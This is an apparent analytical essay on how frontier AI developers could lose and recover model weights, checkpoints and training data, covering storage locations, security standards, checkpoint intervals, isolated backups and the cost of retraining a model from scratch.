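The weights of a released model are probably a developer's safest files, because every data centre that serves the model needs a copy. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the supply arrangements in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. It uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has begun leasing capacity in data centres that outside partners will run for it.

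A mistake like the one in the UniSuper case at one of these suppliers would therefore be unlikely to destroy a popular Claude model. The suppliers have separate administrators, and none of them should be able to delete files held by the others. Anthropic, however, needs some way to send new models to all of them. According to Forlini, the company spent years building software that distributes work among the different chips and clouds. This reduces its dependence on any one supplier, but Forlini does not say whether the same software, or the staff who run it, could also remove a model everywhere at once. If they could, having four suppliers would give less protection than it seems to.

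Companies often reduce the numerical precision of serving copies to save memory, and rearrange the weights to suit each kind of chip. A developer that recovered only such a copy could resume serving customers, but it might have a slightly degraded starting point for further training and would have no optimizer state.

Unreleased models are probably stored in fewer places. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 OpenAI statement that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft. The statement is three years old, and one company can have many data centres, but it describes a much smaller group than the one that serves a public model. A run in progress may be even more exposed. The training program normally saves its checkpoints to storage close to the chips, because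 moving 14 TB to another site at every save would be slow. Unless someone has arranged for copies elsewhere, the people and programs that manage that one cluster may be able to reach every copy of the newest checkpoints.

Raw data and experiment records are probably in few places too. Some employees will have partial copies on their own machines, but these are becoming rarer. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still had model weights on their laptops, and expected companies to move the weights back into data centres. This plainly reduces the risk of theft, but it also removes some of the accidental isolated copies that could help a developer recover, as the domain controller in Ghana helped Maersk.

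The files with the fewest copies may also become the most valuable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for a company whose models do most of its research. They expect such a company to get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it, so its best model might never be on a public server.

### Fewer copies for thieves to find

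A thief needs only one copy of a model. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights warns that good security elsewhere is no help if a less secure copy exists. It therefore recommends, from the second of its five security levels upwards, that developers keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. At the third level it adds dedicated storage devices. RAND's 2026 report on protecting research insights similarly treats insights as harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely.

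Security conflicts most with recovery at the fifth and highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. At that level, RAND wants security to take strong priority over availability and calls for an irrecoverable key policy, meaning that there should be no alternative way to retrieve an encryption key. This closes a route that thieves could use, but losing the key would make the data permanently unreadable, including any offline backups encrypted with it.

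Thiergart and colleagues try to turn the fifth level into requirements a company could build to, and they list availability as an objective alongside secrecy and integrity. Their draft places systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Because of this limit, a thief would need a long time to send a model out, and so would a developer copying its own checkpoints to another site. But the draft allows larger transfers on encrypted physical media, so a company could still carry a backup from one enclave to another, since even a full 14 TB checkpoint would fit on one large drive.

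The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no section on backups. It is organised as additions to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, but it leaves out that catalogue's family of controls on contingency planning. The omission is weak grounds for criticism, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and the full standard is meant to build on existing government baselines. But a company that worked from the draft alone could protect its weights very well against theft and still have no second enclave to restore them from.

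Some measures protect against both theft and destruction. The draft calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on weights, preferably with a cryptographic mechanism that neither can bypass alone. If a company includes deletion among those operations, a single stolen account can't delete the weights. Limiting the number of people with access should also reduce both risks, though the experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about how far to go. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

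A developer can therefore keep few copies, to limit the risk of theft, and still have some protection against losing them all. Copies that researchers use every day are hard to guard, so there is a strong case for having fewer of them. An encrypted drive in a vault, with its key divided between several people and stored elsewhere, is much less useful to a thief. It needs the same protection as the original, as well as regular updates, but one or two such copies would help recovery more than another dozen on the network. This approach works best for weights and selected checkpoints. It is harder to apply to petabytes of training data, which would need hundreds of drives.

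### What developers disclose, and what would settle it

There is very little public information about frontier developers' backups. The clearest promise is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), which commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic repeated the promise in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, after retiring that model in January 2026. Such a promise matters most for retired models, because a company normally clears them from most of its servers.

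Anthropic committed to keeping model weights for reasons that have little to do with disasters, including the interests of users and researchers and the possibility that models have welfare of their own. It describes keeping the weights as a small and low-cost step, which suggests that storage costs wouldn't be a major obstacle to a second copy. It doesn't say how many copies it keeps, where they are or who can delete them. The promise doesn't cover training checkpoints, datasets or logs, and it may not cover base models, depending on whether Anthropic counts work on them as significant internal use. A company could therefore keep this promise in full and still be unable to resume an interrupted training run after a wipe.

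Official advice is no more specific. Guidance led by the US National Security Agency's AI security centre tells organisations that deploy AI systems to prepare for high availability, which mostly means replication, and for disaster recovery, SecurityWeek reports. No major developer appears to have published results from a test restoring a model or dataset from an isolated copy, so outsiders cannot check whether the market protects availability as well as Banerjee and Aarne believe.

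A useful disclosure could be short and need not help an attacker find the files. For each class of file (released weights, unreleased weights, checkpoints, datasets and logs), the company would say whether any one person, account or supplier could delete every copy. It would also give the age of the newest isolated copy and the date staff last restored one successfully. An outside auditor could confirm the answers without publishing the details.

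The restoration test matters most, because a backup may be incomplete or unreadable and nobody will know until they try to use it. A convincing test would start with clean machines and a team that had no access to the company's normal storage, accounts or keys. The team would use only the isolated copies to restore a released model, resume a paused training run and rebuild a usable part of a dataset. They could compare the restored weights with digital fingerprints taken when the files were saved, and check that the resumed run improved at the same rate as before the pause. The company would then report how much the team recovered, how old the recovered files were and how many hours the work took.

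## How checkpointing frequency limits the loss of a training run

Developers save checkpoints often during a training run, mainly because machines keep breaking. Frequent checkpoints can also limit the loss from a wipe, depending on where they are stored.

Most large runs are synchronous. Thousands of chips each work on a share of the same training step and then exchange results, so when one chip fails, the others have to stop and go back to the last checkpoint. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its 405-billion-parameter model, records 466 stops over 54 days in a run on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Meta planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

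54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives the example of an H100 that fails once every 50,000 hours on average. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would have a failure about every 3 hours, which is close to what Meta found, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 30 minutes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's later rate at one failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of that size.

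### The best interval between saves

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work a training run must repeat after a failure, but it also takes more time. J. W. Young published a formula for the interval that best balances the two in 1974, and J. T. Daly later refined it, so engineers call it the Young–Daly rule. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation.

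Let F be the average time between failures, S the time for which each save stops training, T the interval between saves and R the time needed to restart. Between one failure and the next, the program saves F ÷ T times, which costs F × S ÷ T. When the failure comes, the run is on average halfway to its next save, so it loses T ÷ 2 of work. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) confirms that this average holds whatever statistical pattern the failures follow. Adding the restart gives:

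lost time per failure = (F × S ÷ T) + (T ÷ 2) + R

To find the T that makes this smallest, take the derivative with respect to T and set it to zero:

−(F × S ÷ T²) + ½ = 0

T² = 2 × S × F

T = √(2 × S × F)

The restart time does not affect the best checkpoint interval because it is the same for every interval. At the best interval, the run spends as much time saving checkpoints as it does repeating lost work, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out.

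If each save had stopped the Llama 3 run for one minute (an assumption), the rule would give:

√(2 × 1 minute × 186 minutes) ≈ 19 minutes

Saving and repeated work would then have taken about 10% of the time, before counting restarts. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so each save probably held up the chips for less than a minute. Its storage system held 240 PB across 7,500 servers and could take in 2 TB a second steadily and 7 TB a second at peak. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint would be about 5.7 TB, which that system could write in roughly three seconds at the steady rate.

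Developers don't always follow the rule closely. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers 55 days of pretraining for Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips. During the main stage the program saved about every 2 hours 13 minutes, and each save took about 18 seconds. The run ended abnormally once every 56.2 hours on average, so the best interval was:

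√(2 × 0.3 minutes × 3,372 minutes) ≈ 45 minutes

The team saved checkpoints a third as often as the rule recommends, but lost little extra time as a result. Saves and repeated work took 2.2% of the time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. In a later stage, with longer documents, the team saved every 81.5 minutes, and the share of time lost was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

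Lablup also measured the work lost in 23 abnormal endings. The average loss was 0.98 hours, close to half the usual checkpoint interval, which matches the derivation. The worst losses were two to three hours. Reloading the checkpoint and the data took another 33 minutes on average.

### Saving without stopping

The rule assumes that every save stops the chips, and engineers have been working to remove that pause. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does so by using data already on the network. In data-parallel training, several groups of chips hold the same model, train it on different data and exchange gradients at every step. The previous checkpoint and the new gradients are enough to calculate the next checkpoint. With Checkmate, the network switches send an extra copy of the gradients to a separate set of ordinary processors, which apply the same updates to their own copy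 of the model. The training chips never pause to save, and a failure loses about one step of training.

Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that saving a checkpoint every 30 minutes would have wasted 1.7 million chip-hours over the Llama 3 run. The best conventional interval would have wasted more than 300,000, and Checkmate 4,367. Checkmate would also have needed 166,000 machine-hours on the ordinary processors, leaving a net saving of about $2.6 million. They calculated these figures from Meta's published data, and their own prototype had only 12 training machines. In a separate simulation of a 54-day run on about 16,000 chips, Checkmate saved 70,000 chip-hours even when failures occurred at 0.5% of Meta's rate.

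Another approach is to keep recent checkpoints in memory, which is much faster than remote storage. TierCheck, a system designed by Han and colleagues, stores frequent, compressed updates in the machine's own memory and in a neighbouring machine's, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often. The run recovers from local memory if a program crashes, and from the neighbour's copy if a machine fails. It has to go back to remote storage only if a whole rack of machines is lost.

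Large companies use similar methods. Messer and Kakurin (2025), in *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing*, describe a Google Cloud service that copies checkpoints to other machines' memory and backs them up to cloud storage. Customers of Google's Kubernetes service could previously save only every 30 minutes, and reloading could take another 30 minutes. With the new service, a job on thousands of machines can reload in under a minute. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that saving at every step reduced computing efficiency by 0.71%. *Gemini* (2023) reports that when Google trained its first Gemini models, keeping spare copies in memory helped raise the share of time spent on useful training in the largest job from 85% to 97%.

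Meta now avoids stopping the whole run when a chip fails. Salpekar and colleagues split the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. The other groups keep training while the failed chip's group restarts and copies the current state from one of them. At about 100,000 chips, this cut the delay per failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of useful time from 44% to 80%.

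The same system writes a checkpoint to persistent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. That interval works on a cluster that fails every 18 minutes because the run uses the stored checkpoint only when the entire system restarts, not after every failure. Better recovery from memory therefore gives a developer less reason to write to storage often, and even less reason to send copies elsewhere.

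A training run can recover from some failures without a checkpoint. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, replace a missing block of layers with a weighted average of the blocks on either side, giving more weight to the one that is still changing faster. The result is an approximation, so the model needs some extra training to catch up. They tested the method on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It can't rebuild two adjacent blocks or recover a model that has been lost entirely.

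### The age of the newest isolated copy

All these systems protect against hardware failures, and their designers placed copies according to which machines are likely to fail together. Han and colleagues keep the neighbour's copy in the same rack because racks rarely fail. Google's service puts one copy on a nearby machine and another in a different part of the cluster. These placements make sense for hardware failures, but they may not stop someone from deliberately destroying every copy, because one account may control all the machines. Copies in memory are also lost when the machines restart.

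The Solar Open run saved its checkpoints to one shared storage system, where the amount of data grew from 450 TB to 963 TB in 55 days, mostly because checkpoints accumulated. If a wipe had emptied this system and stopped the run on the last day, with no copy elsewhere, the team would have lost all 55 days of training, even though it had saved a checkpoint within the past few hours.

A wipe that reached only the storage might do much less harm. The chips would still hold the weights and optimizer state of the run in progress, so staff could save them somewhere else, provided that they noticed before anyone restarted the job. But a developer can't count on this, and should base its worst case on the newest isolated copy:

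compute lost ≤ daily cost of the cluster × age of the newest isolated copy in days

The illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. With one isolated copy a week, the limit is:

$4.8 million × 7 days = $33.6 million

The run would also fall up to seven days behind, unless the developer could find more chips. The table gives the loss for other schedules.

| Time between isolated copies | Largest loss of compute | Average loss if the wipe comes at a random time |
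|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $4.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 7 days | $33.6 million | $16.8 million |
| 30 days | $144 million | $72 million |

Hardware fails at random, so the average loss is a fair estimate of the cost of a breakdown. An attacker chooses when to wipe the data, so the largest loss is the safer figure to use when planning for a deliberate wipe. By comparison, a failure that sent the same cluster back to a checkpoint from 33 minutes earlier would cost about $110,000.

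Moving the data isn't a serious obstacle to more frequent copies. A full 14 TB checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model, sent over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, would take:

14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 11,200 seconds ≈ 3.1 hours

A developer could therefore send a checkpoint every day over a connection that is modest for a data centre. Training needn't stop, because the program can send a checkpoint it has already saved. The developer should keep the previous copy until the new one is complete. On a weekly schedule, that previous copy could be seven days and three hours old before it is replaced. The extra three hours would add about $0.6 million to the largest loss.

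The reasoning behind the Young–Daly rule can also suggest how often to make isolated copies. Suppose that each one costs $1,000 in staff time and handling, and that the chance of a wipe is 0.5% a year. Both figures are invented. The daily cost of making copies falls as the interval grows, while the expected loss from a wipe rises, and the total is smallest when:

interval = √(2 × $1,000 ÷ (0.005 ÷ 365 × $4.8 million)) ≈ 5.5 days

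If compute were the only loss, the best interval between copies would then be about a week. If each day of delay cost the developer another $4.8 million, the best interval would fall to 3.9 days. If a copy cost $100 instead of $1,000, the best interval would be less than two days, even without the cost of delay. A developer that has automated copying should probably make isolated copies at least daily.

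Smaller checkpoints would make frequent saving even easier. In *LayerCheck*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's layers change at different speeds during post-training, and saved each layer only when it had changed enough to matter. This cut the total size of the checkpoints by a factor of up to 22.6. A recovered model contains layers saved at different times, but after a restart its error on the training data stayed within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's. Because the latest save does not contain the whole model, an isolated copy would have to include the newest version of every layer, some perhaps hundreds of steps old.

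An isolated copy should also include the run's position in the data. Salpekar and colleagues record this position at every step, in a small separate file, so that the run does not skip or repeat data. A team that lost only this file could still continue the run but might repeat some data.

### When nobody notices at once

The calculation so far assumes that the newest isolated copy is good. Saxena and colleagues consider errors that take longer to detect than the interval between checkpoints. In that case, the newest checkpoints contain the error, and the run has to restart from an older one. The researchers recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, partly because an error detected during a save may corrupt the newest one.

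If an intruder tampered with a run for some time before wiping it, the developer would face the same problem on a larger scale:

compute lost ≤ daily cost × (days between the first tampering and its discovery + days between isolated copies)

With weekly copies and 30 days of unnoticed tampering, the limit on the illustrative cluster rises from $33.6 million to:

$4.8 million × (30 + 7) ≈ $178 million

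This holds only if the developer still has a copy from before the tampering. To be sure of having one at least 30 days old, it would need to keep six weekly copies, or 84 TB in all, which would fit on five 20 TB drives. If it kept only the latest two, neither would be clean and it might have to start again. Systems that protect a run from hardware failures remove old checkpoints to save space, so they can't be relied on to keep a clean copy. Google's service, for instance, deletes older checkpoints automatically once every machine has saved the latest one.

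Cases of accidental corruption give some idea of how long damage takes to discover. In a Meta job on about 32,000 chips, corrupted data or numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. A jump that large is easy to see once someone looks for it. A saboteur trying to avoid detection would make smaller changes, which could take much longer to discover.

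Developers have practice in returning a training run to an earlier state. Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that about 4.5% of computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging. When a measurement looks wrong, Google's system immediately repeats the step and compares the results from each chip. This should catch a faulty chip quickly, but it would not reveal altered training data, because the repeated step would give the same result.

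Staff might also not notice the deletion, because a run that recovers from memory could continue for days without reading its stored checkpoints. If they found out while the job was still running, they could save its current state and lose only the older checkpoints. If they found out because a power cut had stopped the job, they would have to go back to the newest isolated copy. Making isolated copies regularly would also help staff notice the deletion, since the copying program would fail as soon as there was nothing to copy.

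### What reinforcement learning adds

In pretraining, the weights, the optimizer state and a few small files contain nearly all of the run's state. In reinforcement learning, the model may also be partway through thousands of tasks. An attempt at a coding task, for example, takes place in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment in which the model can edit files and run programs). According to *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), resuming an attempt requires saving the text that the model has seen and written, the sandbox's files, and the programs running in it. All three must come from the same moment. If the text records an edit that the restored files don't contain, the model will continue as though the edit were still there.

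Attempts are also slow, with a median duration of 460.8 seconds in measurements by Zhou and colleagues. They found that if 1% of the model's actions failed and each failed attempt had to start again, this stage of training could take 48.7% longer. They propose saving the sandbox while the model composes its next response, when nothing in the sandbox is changing.

Restarting unfinished answers can also distort what the model learns. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so if the program keeps those and restarts the others, it collects too many short answers and trains the model to write briefly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a log that avoids this by recording every token as the model produces it, so that an interrupted answer can continue from where it stopped.

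Reinforcement learning makes it practical to save a complete checkpoint after every step. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) note in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* that a pretraining step takes seconds, so developers usually save only every few tens or hundreds of steps. A reinforcement learning step can take minutes or hours, so pausing for up to five seconds to save after each one adds little to the total time. The machines that generate the model's attempts also hold copies of the weights, which a replacement machine can fetch. However, these copies belong to the same job and don't include the optimizer state.

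A run's state may be spread across several systems. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from the company Cursor, describes separate services for training, for running the model and for its coding environments, with memory snapshots of the environments. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a further separation, in which the model's unfinished attempts now run in sandboxes outside the training job, so they can continue when the scheduler takes the job's chips away. This works well for interruptions, but a developer that backed up only the training job's storage would miss the sandboxes.

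After a wipe, the unfinished attempts would be a small part of the loss. A team that went back to a week-old isolated copy would have to repeat up to seven days of completed steps, but would lose at most a few hours of attempts in progress. It could discard every attempt from the interrupted step, including the finished ones, and restart that step, which would also avoid the bias towards short answers. It would still need working copies of the tasks, the sandbox software and the scoring programs. A backup of the model's checkpoints may not include any of these.

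## What it would cost to train the model again

If no checkpoint survives, not even a copy on the servers that run the model for customers, the developer has to train the model again from random weights. If it still has its data, code and staff, it knows what to run, and most of the cost is chip time.

### Pricing a training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula that the research group Epoch AI uses to price a run:

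cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Operations are the additions and multiplications the whole run needs. Peak speed is how many of them one chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves, which is always well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

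As an illustration, take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, on chips with the H100's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million chip-hours

400 million chip-hours × $2 = $800 million

400 million chip-hours ÷ (100,000 chips × 24 hours) ≈ 167 days

With 200,000 chips the run would take about 84 days and cost the same. The table changes one input at a time.

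| Change to the example | Chip-hours | Cost | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 million | $0.80 billion | 167 |
| Utilisation of 15% | 936 million | $1.87 billion | 390 |
| Price of $1.50 per chip-hour | 400 million | $0.60 billion | 167 |
| Price of $3 per chip-hour | 400 million | $1.20 billion | 167 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵) | 262 million | $0.52 billion | 109 |
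| 10²⁶ operations | 80 million | $0.16 billion | 33 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations | 2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 836 |

Utilisation affects how long the run takes as well as its cost, whereas the price per chip-hour affects only the cost. The example's 35% utilisation is the top of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu use for pretraining. They set that range low because they were pricing runs on the H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and links between chips. At 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $2.8 billion.

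Olmo 3 provides a rough check. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the main stage of the 32-billion-parameter model needed:

6 × 32 × 10⁹ parameters × 6 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

At full speed, the 1,024 chips could have done 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations in the 47 days of pretraining. They averaged about 28% of that rate, counting stoppages and the shorter follow-on stages as lost time. A developer planning a rerun should use an average of this kind, because the schedule has to include days lost to problems. The illustrative run is more than 400 times as large as Olmo 3's.

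Reinforcement learning can raise the bill sharply. The model has to write out its attempts at each task one token at a time, which uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text and at 1% to 10% in their appendix, so nobody should treat it as a settled number. If a fifth of the operations in the example were reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the sum would be:

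reinforcement learning: 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.05 × 3,600) ≈ 562 million chip-hours

everything else: 4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 321 million chip-hours

total: 883 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $1.8 billion

That is more than double the original estimate, for the same number of operations.

### How large and how long frontier runs are

The run in the example is the same size as the largest run that Epoch AI lists as known, which trained Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million, well below the $800 million in the example. Much of the gap may come from how the cost was estimated. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, priced runs both at cloud rental rates and by the wear on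 purchased hardware plus electricity. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, the rental price is the better guide.

The newest models may have needed far more compute than Grok 4, which is more than a year old, but leading developers rarely disclose the size of their runs. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of growth at that rate after Grok 4 gives the 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in the last row of the table. Such a run would take more than two years on 100,000 H100s. To finish it in 84 days, a developer would need about a million H100s or the equivalent in newer chips.

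The biggest training runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 did. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to a larger run for GPT-6.

Training costs have grown more slowly than compute because chips keep getting cheaper per operation. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final run rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, and expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, Grok 4's $500 million would grow to $1.2 billion in a year. An estimate of $800 million is therefore probably low for the largest current models, and a cost of one or two billion dollars would not be surprising.

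Frontier training runs usually last for months, and Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are wasteful, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Its uncertainty range for that limit is about six to fourteen months. The 84-day and 167-day runs in the example are shorter than nine months, but the 390-day run at 15% utilisation is not, so a developer facing that schedule would have to find more chips or train a smaller model.

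### What share of its computing a developer would need

Frontier developers have far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five of them were using in December 2025, converting every kind of chip to the equivalent number of H100s. Anthropic had about 1.19 million, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 1.72 million, and OpenAI about 1.74 million. At Anthropic, the illustrative rerun would take:

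400 million chip-hours ÷ (1.19 million chips × 24 hours) ≈ 14 days

In theory, OpenAI could train the model again in about 10 days. Neither company could actually finish that fast, because many of the chips are serving customers and the rest are of several kinds, spread over many sites. But retraining would take only a small share of the chip-hours either company uses in a year, and both companies have probably grown since.

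Anthropic's prospectus allows a similar comparison in dollars. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent that amount in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research and development took most of it and that serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third. Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable assumption for research:

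$8.945 billion × ⅔ ÷ 6 months ≈ $1.0 billion a month

On that assumption, an $800 million rerun would use about 80% of one month's research compute. If research took only half of the total, the rerun would use slightly more than a month's worth. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, which relies on reporting by The Information, supports a figure between the two. It puts spending at about $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so research was 60% of the combined amount.

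Spending was rising quickly, so the second quarter gives a more current picture. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute that quarter, according to Forlini. The table compares the quarter's spending on research compute with the different rerun costs calculated above.

| Cost of the rerun | Share of the quarter's research compute, if research is two-thirds of the total | Share if research is half |
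|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | 21% | 29% |
| $1.8 billion | 47% | 63% |
| $4.0 billion | 107% | 143% |

We can also use the same figures to check the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If Anthropic had still been using 1.19 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter, it would have paid about $2.15 per chip-hour. It had probably added chips since December, so the average was probably lower, and $2 looks about right for capacity booked in advance.

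A rerun after a wipe would be unplanned, though, and computing booked at short notice costs more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes an amended prospectus in which Anthropic blamed its loss for the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Anthropic said the short-term computing cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more. At $3 per chip-hour, the rerun would cost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of that $5.0 billion. A large developer can evidently rent on this scale, though capacity scattered over many sites may not be suitable for one large training run.

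The company could instead retrain the model on chips it has already reserved. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic can't cancel 70% by value of its $630 billion of infrastructure deals, so it pays for that capacity whether or not it uses it. A rerun on reserved chips would add little to the cash bill, but it would displace other work those chips could have done.

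Either way, the bill would not threaten the company's survival. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. An $800 million rerun would take about 0.5% of that. A smaller developer could be in financial trouble. Denain and Wu put a year's research compute at $141 million for MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and $216 million for another, Z.ai. Their models are much cheaper to train, but neither company could afford to repeat a run of this size.

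### Why more money does not always save time

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. Extra chips can speed up a step by sharing its work, or they can process more data in each step so that the run needs fewer steps. Both methods eventually stop helping, because chips that share the work more finely spend more of their time exchanging results, and beyond a certain amount, adding data to a step improves the model very little.

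Reinforcement learning is even harder to speed up. Each step has to wait for the model to finish its attempts, which can be slow on long coding tasks. More machines allow more attempts at once but don't shorten each attempt. A stage of 1,000 steps at an hour each would last about 42 days however many chips the developer had, unless engineers found ways to overlap the steps.

The final safety tests also have to wait for a finished model. Here is an invented schedule for the illustrative run on 200,000 chips, with two weeks to prepare clean machines and a month for testing:

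14 + 84 (pretraining) + 42 (reinforcement learning) + 30 = 170 days

If pretraining scaled perfectly, 400,000 chips would cut the total to 128 days and 800,000 would cut it to 107. Even with unlimited chips, the total would be 86 days. Quadrupling the cluster to 800,000 chips would therefore save only 37% of the time, and less in practice because real clusters don't scale perfectly.

Some of these waits could overlap. Staff can rebuild the testing systems while pretraining runs, and can try out post-training on small models or early checkpoints. A developer that had rehearsed a recovery would probably lose less time between stages. Still, a developer seems unlikely to retrain a frontier model in under two months unless some useful starting point has survived.

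### Ways to make a rerun cheaper

Time itself lowers the price of matching an old model. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together these make the same performance about four times cheaper a year later:

$800 million ÷ (3 × 1.35) ≈ $200 million

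For a two-year-old model, the cost falls to about $50 million. These figures are field-wide averages with wide ranges. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, matching the one-year-old model would cost about $300 million; if they improved sixfold, it would cost about $100 million. Retraining a model lost on the day it was finished would be no cheaper, because its recipe already includes everything the team knew. A developer also doesn't benefit from cheaper chips if it has committed to older ones at a fixed price.

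A single improvement in training methods can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. These figures are rough. The example is meant to describe GPT-4.5, but in a footnote to the same article Epoch AI puts that model's cost only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. The saving also varies a good deal by task, and Epoch AI thinks it applies best to work such as coding and search.

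#### Knowing what works

When the team trains the model again, it can skip the settings that made training unstable, the variants it abandoned and most of the experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that experiments use more research compute than final training runs do.

Outsiders can copy results quickly, which suggests how useful this knowledge is. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. These teams had little more than public information. The original developer would have its own code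 and the people who wrote it, so it should do better, although it would usually have a harder target.

#### A surviving base model

If its base model had survived, the Olmo 3 team would have saved more than four-fifths of the cost of retraining. Epoch AI reports that until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so frontier developers would then have saved an even larger share.

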